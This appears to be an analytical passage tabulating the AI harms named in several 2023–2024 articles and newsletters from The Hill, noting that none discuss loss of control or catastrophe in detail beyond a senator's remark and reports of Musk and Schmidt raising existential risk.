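The table lists the harms named in three articles and four newsletters from The Hill. Klar signed all four newsletters, two of them with Ines Kagubare, but newsletter items can summarise colleagues' reporting. Only the first of the three articles is certainly hers.

| Date | Item | AI harms named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Article on the AI race | False answers, deliberate disinformation, bias, collection of personal data, surveillance in China |
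| February 2023 | Newsletter on the same article | False answers, products released too early |
| July 2023 | Newsletter on White House and Senate meetings | Scams against older people, discrimination in hiring |
| August 2023 | Article on the forum's guests | None specifically |
| September 2023 | Newsletter previewing the forum | None specifically |
| September 2023 | Article on the forum | Deceptive political advertising, an unspecified danger to the public |
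| May 2024 | Newsletter on the Senate roadmap | Deceptive election content |

The COPIED Act story also covers the use of creative work without permission, and the Bloomberg Law article covers discrimination against autistic applicants. Klar's newsletter covered AI's growing use of electricity in 2024.

None of the seven items discusses loss of human control over AI or an AI catastrophe in detail. The closest is a remark in the July 2023 newsletter. After the Senate's first classified briefing on AI, Republican John Kennedy told reporters the technology could make people's lives better, then added, "If it doesn't kill us first," as The Hill reported.

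At the first forum, Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The Hill quoted Musk only on the need for oversight of "a potential danger to the public". Reporters had to rely on what people told them outside the room, which may explain the difference. Schumer devoted part of a later forum, in December 2023, to "doomsday scenarios". The seven items are a small share of Klar's technology coverage, and she may have written about catastrophic risk elsewhere.
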